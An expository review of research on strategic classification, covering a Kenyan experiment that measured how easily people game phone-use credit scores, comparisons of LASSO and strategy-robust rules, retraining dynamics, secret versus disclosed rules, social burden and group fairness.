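| Missed calls made to others | 1.91 | 96 cents |
| People who text you | 6.04 | $3.02 |
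| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | $9,880 |

Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming calls, which require somebody else to act. People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9% easier. Unexplained differences between people were much larger. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

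The estimation method pushes costs upwards where it finds little response, so the estimate of $9,880 to lengthen evening calls by ten seconds means only that the rewards on offer had no clear effect. Some of the low costs are also uncertain. For example, each cent of reward per text added about 25 texts a week, but with a standard error of 16.

The effects of one behaviour on another were even harder to measure. Rewarding missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most estimates of these effects were too imprecise to use, so the researchers set all the effects to zero. The assumption of quadratic costs fit the data fairly well, since behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, although people reacted less to deductions.

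### The test against LASSO

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Other offers rewarded people for appearing intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The experiment randomly varied whether the payment came from a strategy-robust rule or from LASSO, a standard method that fits a linear rule and drops features that add little. It also randomly varied whether participants saw only the target or the full formula, with sliders to calculate their earnings. Every rule used at most three behaviours.

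The two rules for income show how the costs changed the weights.

| Behaviour | LASSO, cents per action | Strategy-robust, cents per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Under the LASSO rule, a typical participant should send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035). The strategy-robust rule reduces that drop to about three and keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change.

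The next table gives the typical gap, across all targets, between what people received and what they should have received. It comes from the August 2026 appendix to the article, which the *American Economic Review* published that year.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised LASSO's error by 23%. A disclosed strategy-robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than the secret LASSO rule and 11% higher than the secret strategy-robust rule. The October 2025 draft also reported 23% and 9.3%. The 2020 draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reported 23% and about 8%, and the 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported 17% and 6%.

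With the formula disclosed, the strategy-robust rules beat LASSO by 11%, a difference that would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose targets for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, so the average gain elsewhere may be smaller. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence to begin with.

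Another comparison in the appendix makes the 23% cost of disclosure look less certain. It excludes participants who had earlier earned rewards for the behaviours that a rule used, and so had practice in changing them. Among the rest, the strategy-robust rules still did better than LASSO when disclosed, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. But LASSO's error was higher, at $5.12, when its formula was secret, so disclosure appeared to help it. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of $0.45 and may be too high. The advantage of strategy-robust rules under disclosure is therefore better established than the cost of disclosure.

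### How precise do the costs have to be?

The cost model predicted that the strategy-robust rules would have an error of $4.02 under disclosure, close to the actual $4.13. For LASSO it predicted about $7.80, far above the actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that are dangerous under gaming, and that precise costs may not be essential. Allowing for differences between people mattered more, since without them the model ranked disclosed rules about as poorly as a model in which nobody games.

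Two simulations based on the measured costs support the idea that rough cost estimates can be enough. In the first, LASSO could use only the costlier half of the behaviours. For income, this lowered its predicted error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the strategy-robust rule's $3.59. A defender who knew only which behaviours were hard to change would therefore have gained nearly all of that rule's advantage. For intelligence, dropping the easily changed behaviours made no real difference, and the strategy-robust rule was better by only a cent or two.

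For the second simulation, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly American online workers plus 13 experts, to guess how far Kenyans would change their phone use for given rewards. The costs implied by the answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Respondents also saw little difference between behaviours. For the seven behaviours in the simulated rules, the highest guess was about one and a half times the lowest, while the highest measured cost was about a hundred times the lowest. Even so, a rule based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the predicted gain for income, though none for intelligence.

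These results are consistent with the proof that a small error in the cost of manipulation can ruin a classifier. That proof concerns a sharp cut-off with many people close to it, whereas a payment that rises smoothly changes only a little when people move slightly further than expected.

### Repeated retraining

A defender could skip the measurement and refit the rule to whatever people do. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features and a population in which half the people found gaming ten times as easy as the other half did. The first feature was the most informative and the easiest to change.

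| Rule | Squared error on the data used to fit it | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Second fit | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Third fit | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| 1,001st fit | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| 1,002nd fit | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Fit to all past data, after 1,000 rounds | 7.98 | 7.19 |
| Strategy-robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Each refit fixes the last problem but creates another. When the first feature has a large weight, people inflate it, so the next rule shifts weight to the other two. People then stop inflating the first feature, it looks informative again, and the next refit restores its weight. The rule seems accurate every time the defender fits it. If the defender keeps all the past data, the swings shrink and the rule ends up close to the strategy-robust result, but only after several rounds with large errors.

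The same simulation with the costs measured in Kenya gave much less dramatic results. Retraining came close to the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule ended up less accurate than before any retraining. The strategy-robust rule had an advantage in both simulations because the simulated people responded according to the model used to produce it.

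### Learning from behaviour alone

Many defenders can't run a separate experiment, but they see how agents respond to each classifier they deploy. Economists call such choices revealed preferences because they show what a person wants. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, used them to learn a linear classifier. In each round, the learner publishes a classifier θₜ, one agent responds, and the learner sees the features the agent presented and the true label. The learner never sees the agent's honest features or cost function, both of which may differ between agents.

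Their measure of success is Stackelberg regret. Write zₜ(θ) for the features that agent t would present to classifier θ, and yₜ for the agent's true label. After T rounds,

Stackelberg regret = Σ ℓ(θₜ, zₜ(θₜ), yₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ, zₜ(θ), yₜ).

In the second sum, every agent responds anew to the alternative classifier. Ordinary regret instead uses the features that agents actually presented, zₜ(θₜ), in both sums.

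If the college keeps its cut-off at 65, its ordinary regret stays at zero, but its Stackelberg regret grows by five for every 101 applicants, because a cut-off of 70 would have produced no mistakes. Chen, Liu and Podimata proved that in some cases, any learner that keeps one kind of regret low lets the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

To find a good classifier efficiently, Dong and colleagues need the loss to be convex in the classifier's weights, so that moving downhill leads to the best one. Take the quadratic costs of the Kenyan model and an agent who wants a high score w·x. The agent's best response raises the score to

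w·x + wᵀC⁻¹w.

The added term is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of w. The loss stays convex for unqualified agents, because a higher score raises their loss, but not for qualified agents, because a higher score lowers theirs and so turns the bowl upside down. Dong and colleagues therefore assume that only unqualified agents respond. This is plausible for email, since few honest senders study the spam filter, but not for a college where qualified applicants also buy points.

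A convex cost function need not be quadratic, provided that the cost depends only on the change made and that multiplying the change by k multiplies the cost by kʳ, for some r above 1. The agent must also value a higher score for its own sake, as the Kenyan participants did. If the agent only wants to pass a cut-off, its behaviour changes in jumps, and so does the loss.

Since the learner doesn't know C, it can't calculate the slope of the loss. It estimates the slope by trial instead:

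1. Nudge the current weights slightly in a random direction and publish the result.
2. Observe the loss on the agent who responds.
3. Move the weights away from the nudge, by a larger step if the loss was larger.

One such step is a poor guide, but over many agents the steps average out to a move that lowers the loss. The random nudges serve the same purpose as the random rewards in Kenya, but the learner finds out only how the weights affect its own loss, not how much manipulation costs the agents. Learning is slow. Stackelberg regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per agent can take 16 times as many agents.

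Chen and colleagues dropped the convexity assumptions and studied agents who want only to be on the right side of a line. The learner doesn't need to know each agent's cost function, but it must know δ, the largest distance an agent can move. If an agent presents z, its true features lie within δ of z, and its response to any other classifier would lie within δ of those features, and so within 2δ of z. Every classifier whose boundary is farther than 2δ from z would have put the agent on the same side as z, so the learner knows its loss without trying it. For classifiers with a boundary closer to z, the learner has to experiment. The algorithm divides the possible classifiers into groups as reports come in and picks among the groups at random, favouring those with low estimated losses.

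### Agents who hide what they can do

Both methods assume that each agent does what is best for them now, but an agent who expects to return may do better by holding back. Suppose a tutoring firm has one client at each unqualified score every year, and the college begins with a cut-off of 60. The clients could buy up to ten points, but the firm stops them at four. The six clients from 50 to 55 then miss out on admission, which would have been worth a total of 15 to them after costs. The college concludes that applicants can add only four points and raises its cut-off to 64 instead of 70. The firm now lets its clients buy up to all ten points, and those from 54 to 59 get in, with a total gain of 15. This makes up for the earlier loss in one year, and the clients gain another 15 in each further year that the college keeps the cut-off at 64.

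Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose reacting more slowly. Suppose an agent values a gain one round later at a share λ of the same gain today. If the learner waits D rounds before using what it has seen, misleading it can be worth at most

λᴰ/(1 − λ)

times the most that the agent could gain in one round. For λ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05. An agent then has almost no reason to give up anything today for the sake of misleading the learner. A more patient agent, with λ = 0.99, requires a delay of about 760 rounds for the same effect. During the delay, the defender also leaves known weaknesses open to anyone who has found them.

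### Attackers who do not volunteer

Spammers and fraudsters will not install a research app, but a defender can still randomise the classifier they face. Björkegren and colleagues give one version of their method for rules already in use and another for people the defender sees only once, such as loan applicants. They tested the second version by keeping one random week of data per person and repeating this many times. Averaged over the repetitions, the cost estimates were almost identical to those from the full data (correlation 0.9987), although estimates from any single repetition were noisier. A spam filter could use slightly different weights for different batches of mail and compare what arrives.

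The comparison works only if attackers notice the differences. When the Kenyan participants did not know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction it rewarded. When they knew it, 75% went in the rewarded direction. A defender with a secret classifier may therefore mistake attackers' ignorance for high manipulation costs, and learn that the costs are lower only after the rule leaks.

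An average is also a poor guide to the attacker who does the most harm. The Kenyan estimates cover ordinary phone owners who could earn at most about $10 a week, and the rule minimises average error across them. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had far more to gain and far better equipment. His attack lasted a day, so a learner that adjusts after each loss would have adjusted too late.

Larger stakes can also change the method of attack, not just the amount. One survey respondent said that if a call cost 4 cents a minute and earned 2 cents a second, they would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. Under quadratic costs, each extra minute takes more effort than the last, but leaving the phones on a table takes none. Rewards too small to make this trick worthwhile would not have revealed it.

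## Do people respond as the models assume?

Even when the Kenyan participants knew the full formula, a quarter of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against it. Most of the theory assumes that people do better than this and make a best response. To do so, they have to know the rule and the cost of each change, work out the lowest-cost change that succeeds, and make exactly that change. For example, an applicant at 55 who faces a cut-off of 60 must raise their score by exactly five points.

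### What exact responses do to the data

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that these assumptions are a poor basis for studying yes-or-no decisions. Agents who respond exactly either move to the cut-off and stop there or stay where they are, so the data should show a spike at the cut-off and an empty stretch just below it. This pattern remains when costs differ between agents, because an agent's cost affects whether they move but not where they stop. If agents settle for a nearly best response, the spike spreads out, but the stretch below the cut-off stays empty because no agent takes on the cost of moving only to end up there.

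Real data often don't show the bunching at cut-offs that the models predict. American lenders commonly required a credit score of at least 620 for their best loans, yet scores from 2003 show no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers they get, and some restaurants post fake reviews, but ratings don't bunch at the rounding points. The credit example is not conclusive, since lenders may also have used other information and different cut-offs. Smooth data could also mean that few people tried to game the rule.

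The theory of retraining can also fail when even a few people don't respond exactly. In the college example, every cut-off from 65 to 70 is stable if all applicants respond exactly. Suppose that one applicant in a hundred, at every score, never buys points. With a cut-off of 65, only these applicants report scores from 60 to 64, and all of them are qualified, so a college that retrains will lower its cut-off to 60 to admit them. The other applicants then aim for 60, the cut-off rises back to 65 by one point a year, and the cycle repeats.

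Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cut-offs on a single score, where the chance of being qualified rises with the score. If a randomly chosen share of agents, however small, ignores the rule, no cut-off is stable and retraining swings between two extremes.

Their third objection is that assuming exact best responses leads to overly strict rules. They consider all the ways of responding in which agents never spend more than acceptance is worth and never lose out when the cut-off drops. Among these, under mild conditions, exact best response gives the highest optimal cut-off and so the highest social burden. In the college example, that cut-off is 70. But if six in ten applicants never buy points, a cut-off of 70 makes the equivalent of six errors across the 101 scores, while a cut-off of 60 makes four, and qualified applicants don't have to do anything extra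 to meet it.

### Aiming at a blurred target

In the noisy response model that Jagadeesan and colleagues propose, each agent makes a best response to θ + ξ instead of the true classifier θ, where ξ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose the cut-off is 60 and an applicant has a score of 55. An applicant who thinks the cut-off is 58 raises the score by three points and fails. One who thinks it is 63 raises the score by eight points, three more than necessary, and one who thinks it is 66 decides that eleven points aren't worth the cost and doesn't try. The error can represent confusion about the rule or poor control over one's own score. Because it changes the score agents aim for and isn't added to the score they reach, no agent incurs a cost greater than the value of acceptance.

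Across many agents, the spike and the gap blur into a smooth curve that changes gradually as the classifier changes. This restores a stable point, at least in the local sense that no small adjustment would improve the classifier on its own data. The stable point still exists when some people ignore the rule. In simulations, the best cut-off and the social burden both fell as σ grew.

A designer could estimate σ by asking people what they believe the rule to be, without deploying any new classifier. The guarantee for this approach is loose, however. If σ̃ is the estimate and m is the number of features, the resulting classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

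√( m · |σ² − σ̃²| / min(σ², σ̃²) ).

With one feature and an estimate that is 10% too high, this limit is 46 percentage points. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

### Guessing a secret rule

Many lenders keep their rules secret in the hope that applicants can't game what they can't see. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study applicants who respond by inferring the rule from other people's results. Jury uses a classifier f, and each applicant learns an estimate f̂ from m past decisions and makes a best response to f̂. The price of opacity is

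(error rate when agents respond to f̂) − (error rate when agents respond to f).

A wrong guess about f can only turn an acceptance into a rejection, because agents who can reach a point that f accepts would get in if they knew f, and all others stay out whatever they believe. Secrecy therefore helps Jury when it keeps out unqualified agents and hurts when it keeps out qualified ones. Under disclosure, Jury would have wrongly accepted every unqualified agent that secrecy keeps out. So if secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the error rate under disclosure, most of them must be qualified, and secrecy raises Jury's error rate.

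The college example shows both effects. The table gives the number of scores, out of 101, that lead to a wrong decision when raising a score costs applicants 1 per point.

| Actual cut-off | Applicants know it | They guess one point too low | They guess one point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Raising the cut-off to offset gaming works only if qualified applicants know what score they need. If the cut-off is 70 and applicants guess 69, the guess is wrong about only one score. But everyone with an honest score from 60 to 68 raises it to exactly 69, so ten qualified groups miss out instead of one. By contrast, guessing one point too low helps a college that ignored gaming and set its cut-off at 60, because the unqualified applicants all stop at 59.

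Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Jury used the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues, while the simulated applicants trained a simple classifier on the decisions they had seen. The price of opacity was about nine percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and still about four when they saw 4,096. With few decisions to learn from, about half of the qualified users who would have been accepted if they had known Jury's classifier were rejected. Secrecy therefore does most harm to people who know few other borrowers. But in a simulation with two overlapping groups, the price of opacity stayed negative however much applicants learned, so secrecy helped the designer.

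Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when a designer learns from one agent at a time. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, agents see only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each classifier has γ times the weight of the next newer one. If the designer doesn't randomise, hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the number of starting points from which agents can reach the same features.

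That second multiplier can appear even when the classifier is public. The usual assumption is that agents who can't get a positive classification leave their features unchanged, so the learner sees their true features. If these agents change their features anyway, the learner can't tell what the original features were.

### How people divide their effort

Noisy response assumes that people's errors average out. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found errors mostly in one direction. They asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative on a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed how much weight the system gave to each part, such as the résumé or the cover letter.

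Participants had ten hours to divide among the parts. The first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each. Participants knew the rule and how much each hour would raise a score, so they only had to work out the best split.

| Parts of the application | Weights | Found a best split | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Similar | 21 | 6 |
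| 4 | Similar | 14 | 11 |
| 2 | Unequal | 5 | 19 |
| 4 | Unequal | 1 | 23 |

When the weights were unequal, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the most important part. Participants spent about six hours on it on average when there were two parts, and about four hours when there were four parts. In the four-part version, 18 people spent time on the least important part, though the best plan was to spend none. Participants also tended to favour the résumé, which started with a low score, over a cover letter of equal weight.

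Each group had only about 25 people, and the survey took five or six minutes. Real applicants have more at stake and more time to think, but they seldom get a chart of the weights. The study is good evidence that publishing a rule doesn't by itself produce best responses, but weaker evidence of how large people's errors are in other settings.

In the model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, people who misjudge the classifier's weights may fall short of the boundary, overshoot it, try in vain or give up too early. These errors help the firm if they mostly stop unqualified people and hurt it if they mostly stop qualified ones. In one simulation, a firm that knew about the errors and chose its best classifier accordingly still did worse than it would have with perfectly rational people.

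Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, start from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and chances. People who give more weight to what they lose by trying than to what they could gain may leave their features unchanged when a rational agent would change them. A classifier built for rational agents then "over-defends" and rejects qualified people who changed nothing. Other people overrate their chances and do more than a rational agent would, so the classifier "under-defends".

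With a single cut-off, scoring further above it doesn't change the decision. Under-defence is harmful when unqualified people spend more than acceptance is worth, such as an applicant at 59 who buys eleven points to reach 70. Noisy response rules out this behaviour by assumption. *Beyond Rational Illusion* reports that training that accounts for these biases substantially outperformed standard methods on several real datasets and in experiments with people.

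### Advice from language models

Applicants who can't work out a good response may ask a chatbot. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared the advice of three OpenAI models with a theoretical response in five settings, each with 1,000 simulated people. They gave the models a person's features and asked how much effort to put into changing each one, telling them that an effort of e costs e²/2 and that the reward is the increase in the person's chance of success. The models didn't see the decision rule, whereas the theoretical agents knew which changes would raise their score fastest. The table shows the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

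| Setting | Theoretical response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| High income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for people who follow such advice. Loan approval is an exception, where the models achieved at most about a tenth of the theoretical gain. The theoretical agents put most of their effort into taking out more real-estate loans and some into lowering their income, because the classifier rewarded both. GPT-5, which had to guess the classifier's rule, gave people the sensible advice to reduce their debts and earn more, but this barely raised their scores because the rule didn't match common sense.

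The language models also spread effort more evenly than the theoretical agents. In hiring, the theoretical agents put nearly all their effort into computer skills, while GPT-5 also recommended a good deal of education. A designer who protects only the feature that theoretical agents focus on could therefore miss much of what applicants do when they follow a language model's advice.

The comparison is a weaker guide to how much effort people should make. By the formula in the instructions, the theoretical efforts cost about 0.5 in every setting, more than any of the gains in the table, because the theoretical model rescales the slope of the rule to a fixed length. Its agents therefore make about the same effort however little it achieves, whereas a fully rational agent would make less. The newest of the three models dates from August 2025, and later ones may guess hidden rules better.

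### Skilled attackers and ordinary applicants

Exam results from New York high schools suggest that some people do respond almost exactly as the models assume. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research showing that the number of students at each score used to jump at the pass marks because teachers, who graded the exams, nudged failing scores up to a pass. Reforms in 2012 largely ended the practice, and the jumps disappeared. Students had reason to pass both before and after the reforms but couldn't aim for an exact score, while the teachers knew the pass mark and controlled the result.

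Skilled attackers are often in a position more like the teachers' than the students'. A spammer can send test messages until one gets through, and the Kenyan fraudster studied a lender's approvals for months. An ordinary borrower applies once and learns little from the answer. This is a reason to expect professionals to respond more exactly. The exam case is only indirect evidence for this, because changing a mark cost the teachers almost nothing.

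Raising the cut-off works badly for a defender when some people respond exactly and others don't respond at all. Suppose that unqualified applicants to the college hire an expert and respond exactly, while qualified applicants never buy points. A cut-off of 60 admits ten unqualified groups, a cut-off of 70 rejects ten qualified ones, and every cut-off in between also produces ten errors. Keeping the cut-off secret could make matters worse, because experts can test the rule repeatedly and would be misled less than applicants who see few decisions.

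## Should the classifier commit first, and who pays for it?

A designer can commit to a rule that anticipates gaming or keep refitting the rule to current behaviour. The college does the first when it sets a cut-off of 70, and the second when it starts at 60 and ends up at 65. A designer who commits and predicts the responses correctly reaches the performative optimum, the model with the lowest error after deployment. Retraining, if it settles, ends at a stable point, a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces. Both results assume that agents respond to the rule now in force. Agents who anticipate the retraining can steer it, possibly to a third outcome.

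### Speed decides who leads

Ride-sharing drivers have sometimes logged off together to make the pricing algorithm detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on. The drivers move first and the algorithm reacts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of moves depends on which side adapts faster.

The side that updates more slowly leads, because the other side has time to react fully to its choice. Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week. If the provider keeps the same filter for months, the spammers do best to write emails that beat that filter. If the provider retrains every few hours, they do best to write emails that will still get through after the filter has been retrained on them. Zrnic and colleagues prove that a designer who updates much more slowly than the agents can reach the best outcome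 for a designer who leads. If the designer updates much faster, play approaches the best outcome for agents who lead.

Both sides can prefer the agents to lead. In a one-feature version of their regression example, honest features x have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is x plus noise. Every agent adds the same amount m, at most 2, to the feature. The designer predicts θ times the reported feature, so agents gain mθ on average, and the squared error beyond the noise is

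(1 − θ)² + m²θ².

| Order of moves | Inflation m | Weight θ | Agents' gain | Squared error beyond the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer commits | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Designer retrains, agents respond to the current model | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Designer retrains, agents anticipate it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A designer who expects the maximum inflation gives the feature little weight. Agents who know that the designer will refit to their behaviour gain by inflating the feature less, because it then gets a higher weight. The stable point and the performative optimum coincide in this example, but both sides do better at a different outcome.

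The example depends on two assumptions. First, the prediction has no constant term. If it had one, the designer could subtract the inflation, which is the same for everybody, and the order of moves would not matter. Second, the agents act as a single player. If everyone else adds 1, an individual who adds 2 gains 1.0 instead of 0.5 and barely affects the model, so restraint requires coordination.

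Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression. If only unqualified agents can change their features, neither side does worse when the agents lead. In simulations where agents could move by 2, both sides did better when the agents led if 10% or 50% of agents were qualified. The order made no difference when 90% were qualified, or when agents could only move by 1. The college, by contrast, can't gain by following, because committing to 70 already removes every error.

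### Would hostile attackers fit this model?

The theorems assume that agents adapt at a fixed pace that the designer can measure, and that one side adapts much faster than the other. They also assume that agents learn well enough for their average regret to shrink towards zero. A large spam operation that sends mail every day might come close to this. It controls enough of the traffic to influence retraining, and it cares about clicks over many months.

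Other attackers fit the model badly. Rival spammers have no reason to hold back for one another's benefit. The Kenyan fraudster took his money in one day, so his long-run average didn't matter to him. Attackers can also choose when to change tactics. Zrnic and colleagues point out that this creates a contest over speed, and that if both sides want to lead, each might keep waiting for the other to move.

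Fast retraining has a different justification against an attacker who wants the classifier to make any error at all. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, moving second is never worse than moving first, because the second player can respond to what the first has done. This favours a defender who reacts quickly, but only if the attack continues until the retrained classifier is in use.

### What qualified people pay

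Committing to a rule that anticipates gaming usually means setting a higher bar, and qualified people have to clear it too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a classifier f as

E[ min over z with f(z) = accept of c(x, z) | y = qualified ].

This is the average cost qualified people would have to bear to be accepted, including those who would decide acceptance isn't worth it.

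Suppose that scores at the college are spread evenly over all values from 0 to 100, so qualified applicants' honest scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100. With a cut-off of 70 and a price of 1 per point, a quarter of qualified applicants fall below the cut-off and need five more points on average, so the burden is 5/4, or 1.25. With whole-number scores, it is 55/41, or about 1.34. For evenly spread scores over all values and any cut-off s from 60 to 100, the burden is (s − 60)²/80.

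| Cut-off | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 0 |
| 65 | 5% | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0% | 1.25 |
| 75 | 5% | 2.81 |
| 80 | 10% | 5.00 |

Raising the bar from 60 to 65 removes half of the errors and imposes a quarter of the burden of a bar at 70. Going from 65 to 70 removes the other half but adds three times as much burden, because each increase puts additional qualified applicants below the bar and raises the cost for those already below it. A college that cares about its applicants' spending might therefore prefer 65, where retraining happened to stop, to the more accurate 70.

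Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general when costs are "outcome monotonic". This means that moving to features that go with a higher chance of being qualified costs more the higher that chance is, and moving to features with an equal or lower chance is free. The argument has three steps:

1. Agents look for the cheapest accepted point, which is the one with the lowest chance of being qualified. Every classifier therefore has the same effect as some cut-off on that chance.
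2. As the cut-off rises from the best value for honest data, accuracy after gaming rises to a maximum and then falls.
3. The social burden never falls as the cut-off rises, and two cut-offs with different accuracy always have different burdens.

Any classifier that is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming therefore imposes a higher burden. The most accurate classifier has the highest burden of any worth considering, because a stricter one would raise the burden and lower accuracy. Milli and colleagues also study Nash equilibria, in which each side's choice is best given the other's. Under mild conditions, these equilibria form a range of cut-offs that ends at the most accurate one, like the college's stable cut-offs from 65 to 70. A designer who accepts any cut-off in this range can choose one with a lower burden than the most accurate one.

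The theorem assumes that costs are fixed, so it doesn't rule out avoiding the trade-off by changing those costs, as audits do. The acceptable burden depends on the setting. After a natural disaster, the people who most need aid may be the least able to meet an extra requirement, but false claims use up money meant for them. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend an intermediate cut-off. They also suggest raising a cut-off gradually when people need time to learn how to game it. Self-published romance authors, for example, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

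### When groups face different prices

The burden is uneven if the same change costs some people more. At a cut-off of 70, qualified applicants whose costs are half as high have an average burden of 0.63, compared with 1.25 for those with full costs. At 80, the averages are 2.50 and 5.00, so the gap grows from 0.63 to 2.50. Milli and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same honest features but one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the gap never shrinks as the cut-off rises.

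The gap also grows if costs are equal but qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They didn't measure the cost of raising a score, but made the simple assumption that each extra point costs everyone the same. Under that assumption, raising the lending threshold widened the gap in burden.

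Unequal costs also affect who gets in. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study a designer who knows both groups' costs but must apply one rule to everybody. With one feature, the designer would prefer a higher cut-off for the low-cost group. Any sensible common cut-off lies between the two groups' preferred cut-offs, so every mistake favours the low-cost group. With a cut-off of 75, the college wrongly admits half-price applicants who started between 55 and 60 and wrongly rejects full-price applicants who started between 60 and 65. Hu and colleagues prove the same pattern for several features with linear costs.

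Paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can make both groups worse off. Suppose the college uses a cut-off of 70 because most applicants pay full price for tutoring, and then offers to pay half of those applicants' tutoring bills. Everyone can now afford twenty points, so the college raises its cut-off to 80 and makes no mistakes, but only the college gains. A subsidised applicant with an honest score of 65 used to buy five points for 5 and now buys fifteen for 7.50. One with 75 used to pay nothing and now pays 2.50. The applicants who already had cheap tutoring also pay more, or lose a place they didn't deserve.

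In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, some qualified members of the subsidised group lose their places. The designer pays 44% of the group's costs and raises the bar from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qualified members who started between 0.300 and 0.348 can then no longer reach it. Subsidies don't always do harm. If the college had already set its cut-off at 80, the same offer would let the college admit qualified applicants it had been rejecting and would halve the price for the rest. The harm comes from raising the bar in response to the subsidy, and a designer can choose not to raise it.

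A designer can also aim to minimise the error rate of whichever group has the highest one, as Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) do in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*. For the college, this means a cut-off of 75, which gets 5% of decisions wrong in each group, whatever the groups' sizes. When every group has a separable cost function, their method extends the search of Hardt and colleagues, with a running time that grows exponentially in the number of groups. Despite the equal error rates, the groups are still treated unequally at 75, because all the college's errors help one group and hurt the other, and qualified full-price applicants still bear twice the burden.

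### When a change is an improvement

All these calculations assume that applicants learn nothing from the tutoring that buys them points. If they do learn something, a higher cut-off keeps out some people who would have become qualified. The table shows how the lowest error-free cut-off changes with the share of each bought point that is real learning.

| Share of each point that is real | Lowest cut-off without errors | Honest scores that lead to admission | Applicants who become qualified |
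|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 and above | None |
| Half | 65 | 55 and above | Those from 55 to 60 |
| All | 60 | 50 and above | Those from 50 to 60 |

If half of each point gained through tutoring is real, an applicant at 55 who buys ten points reports 65 and has a true level of 60, which is just enough to qualify. A college that treats all tutoring as gaming and requires a 70 still makes no errors, because the applicants it keeps out never take the lessons and so remain unqualified. The college can't tell from its accuracy that a lower bar would have produced more qualified students at less expense.

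*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that when there is one feature and the chance of being qualified rises with it, the best cut-off lies between the one that ignores people's responses and the one that treats them all as gaming. It concludes that when the designer can't estimate how much people improve, the classifier that treats every response as gaming is the better substitute.

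A higher bar can also encourage improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) let agents choose between manipulation and improvement, which costs more but usually raises the score further. Suppose cheating costs 2 and adds 5 points, while studying costs 6, adds 10 and makes the applicant qualified. With a cut-off of 60, applicants from 55 to 60 cheat their way in. With a cut-off of 65, cheating no longer gets them far enough, so they study, and only applicants from 60 to 65, who are already qualified, cheat. However, applicants from 50 to 55, who would have studied to reach 60, now give up. The higher bar therefore increases studying only if more applicants start between 55 and 60 than between 50 and 55.

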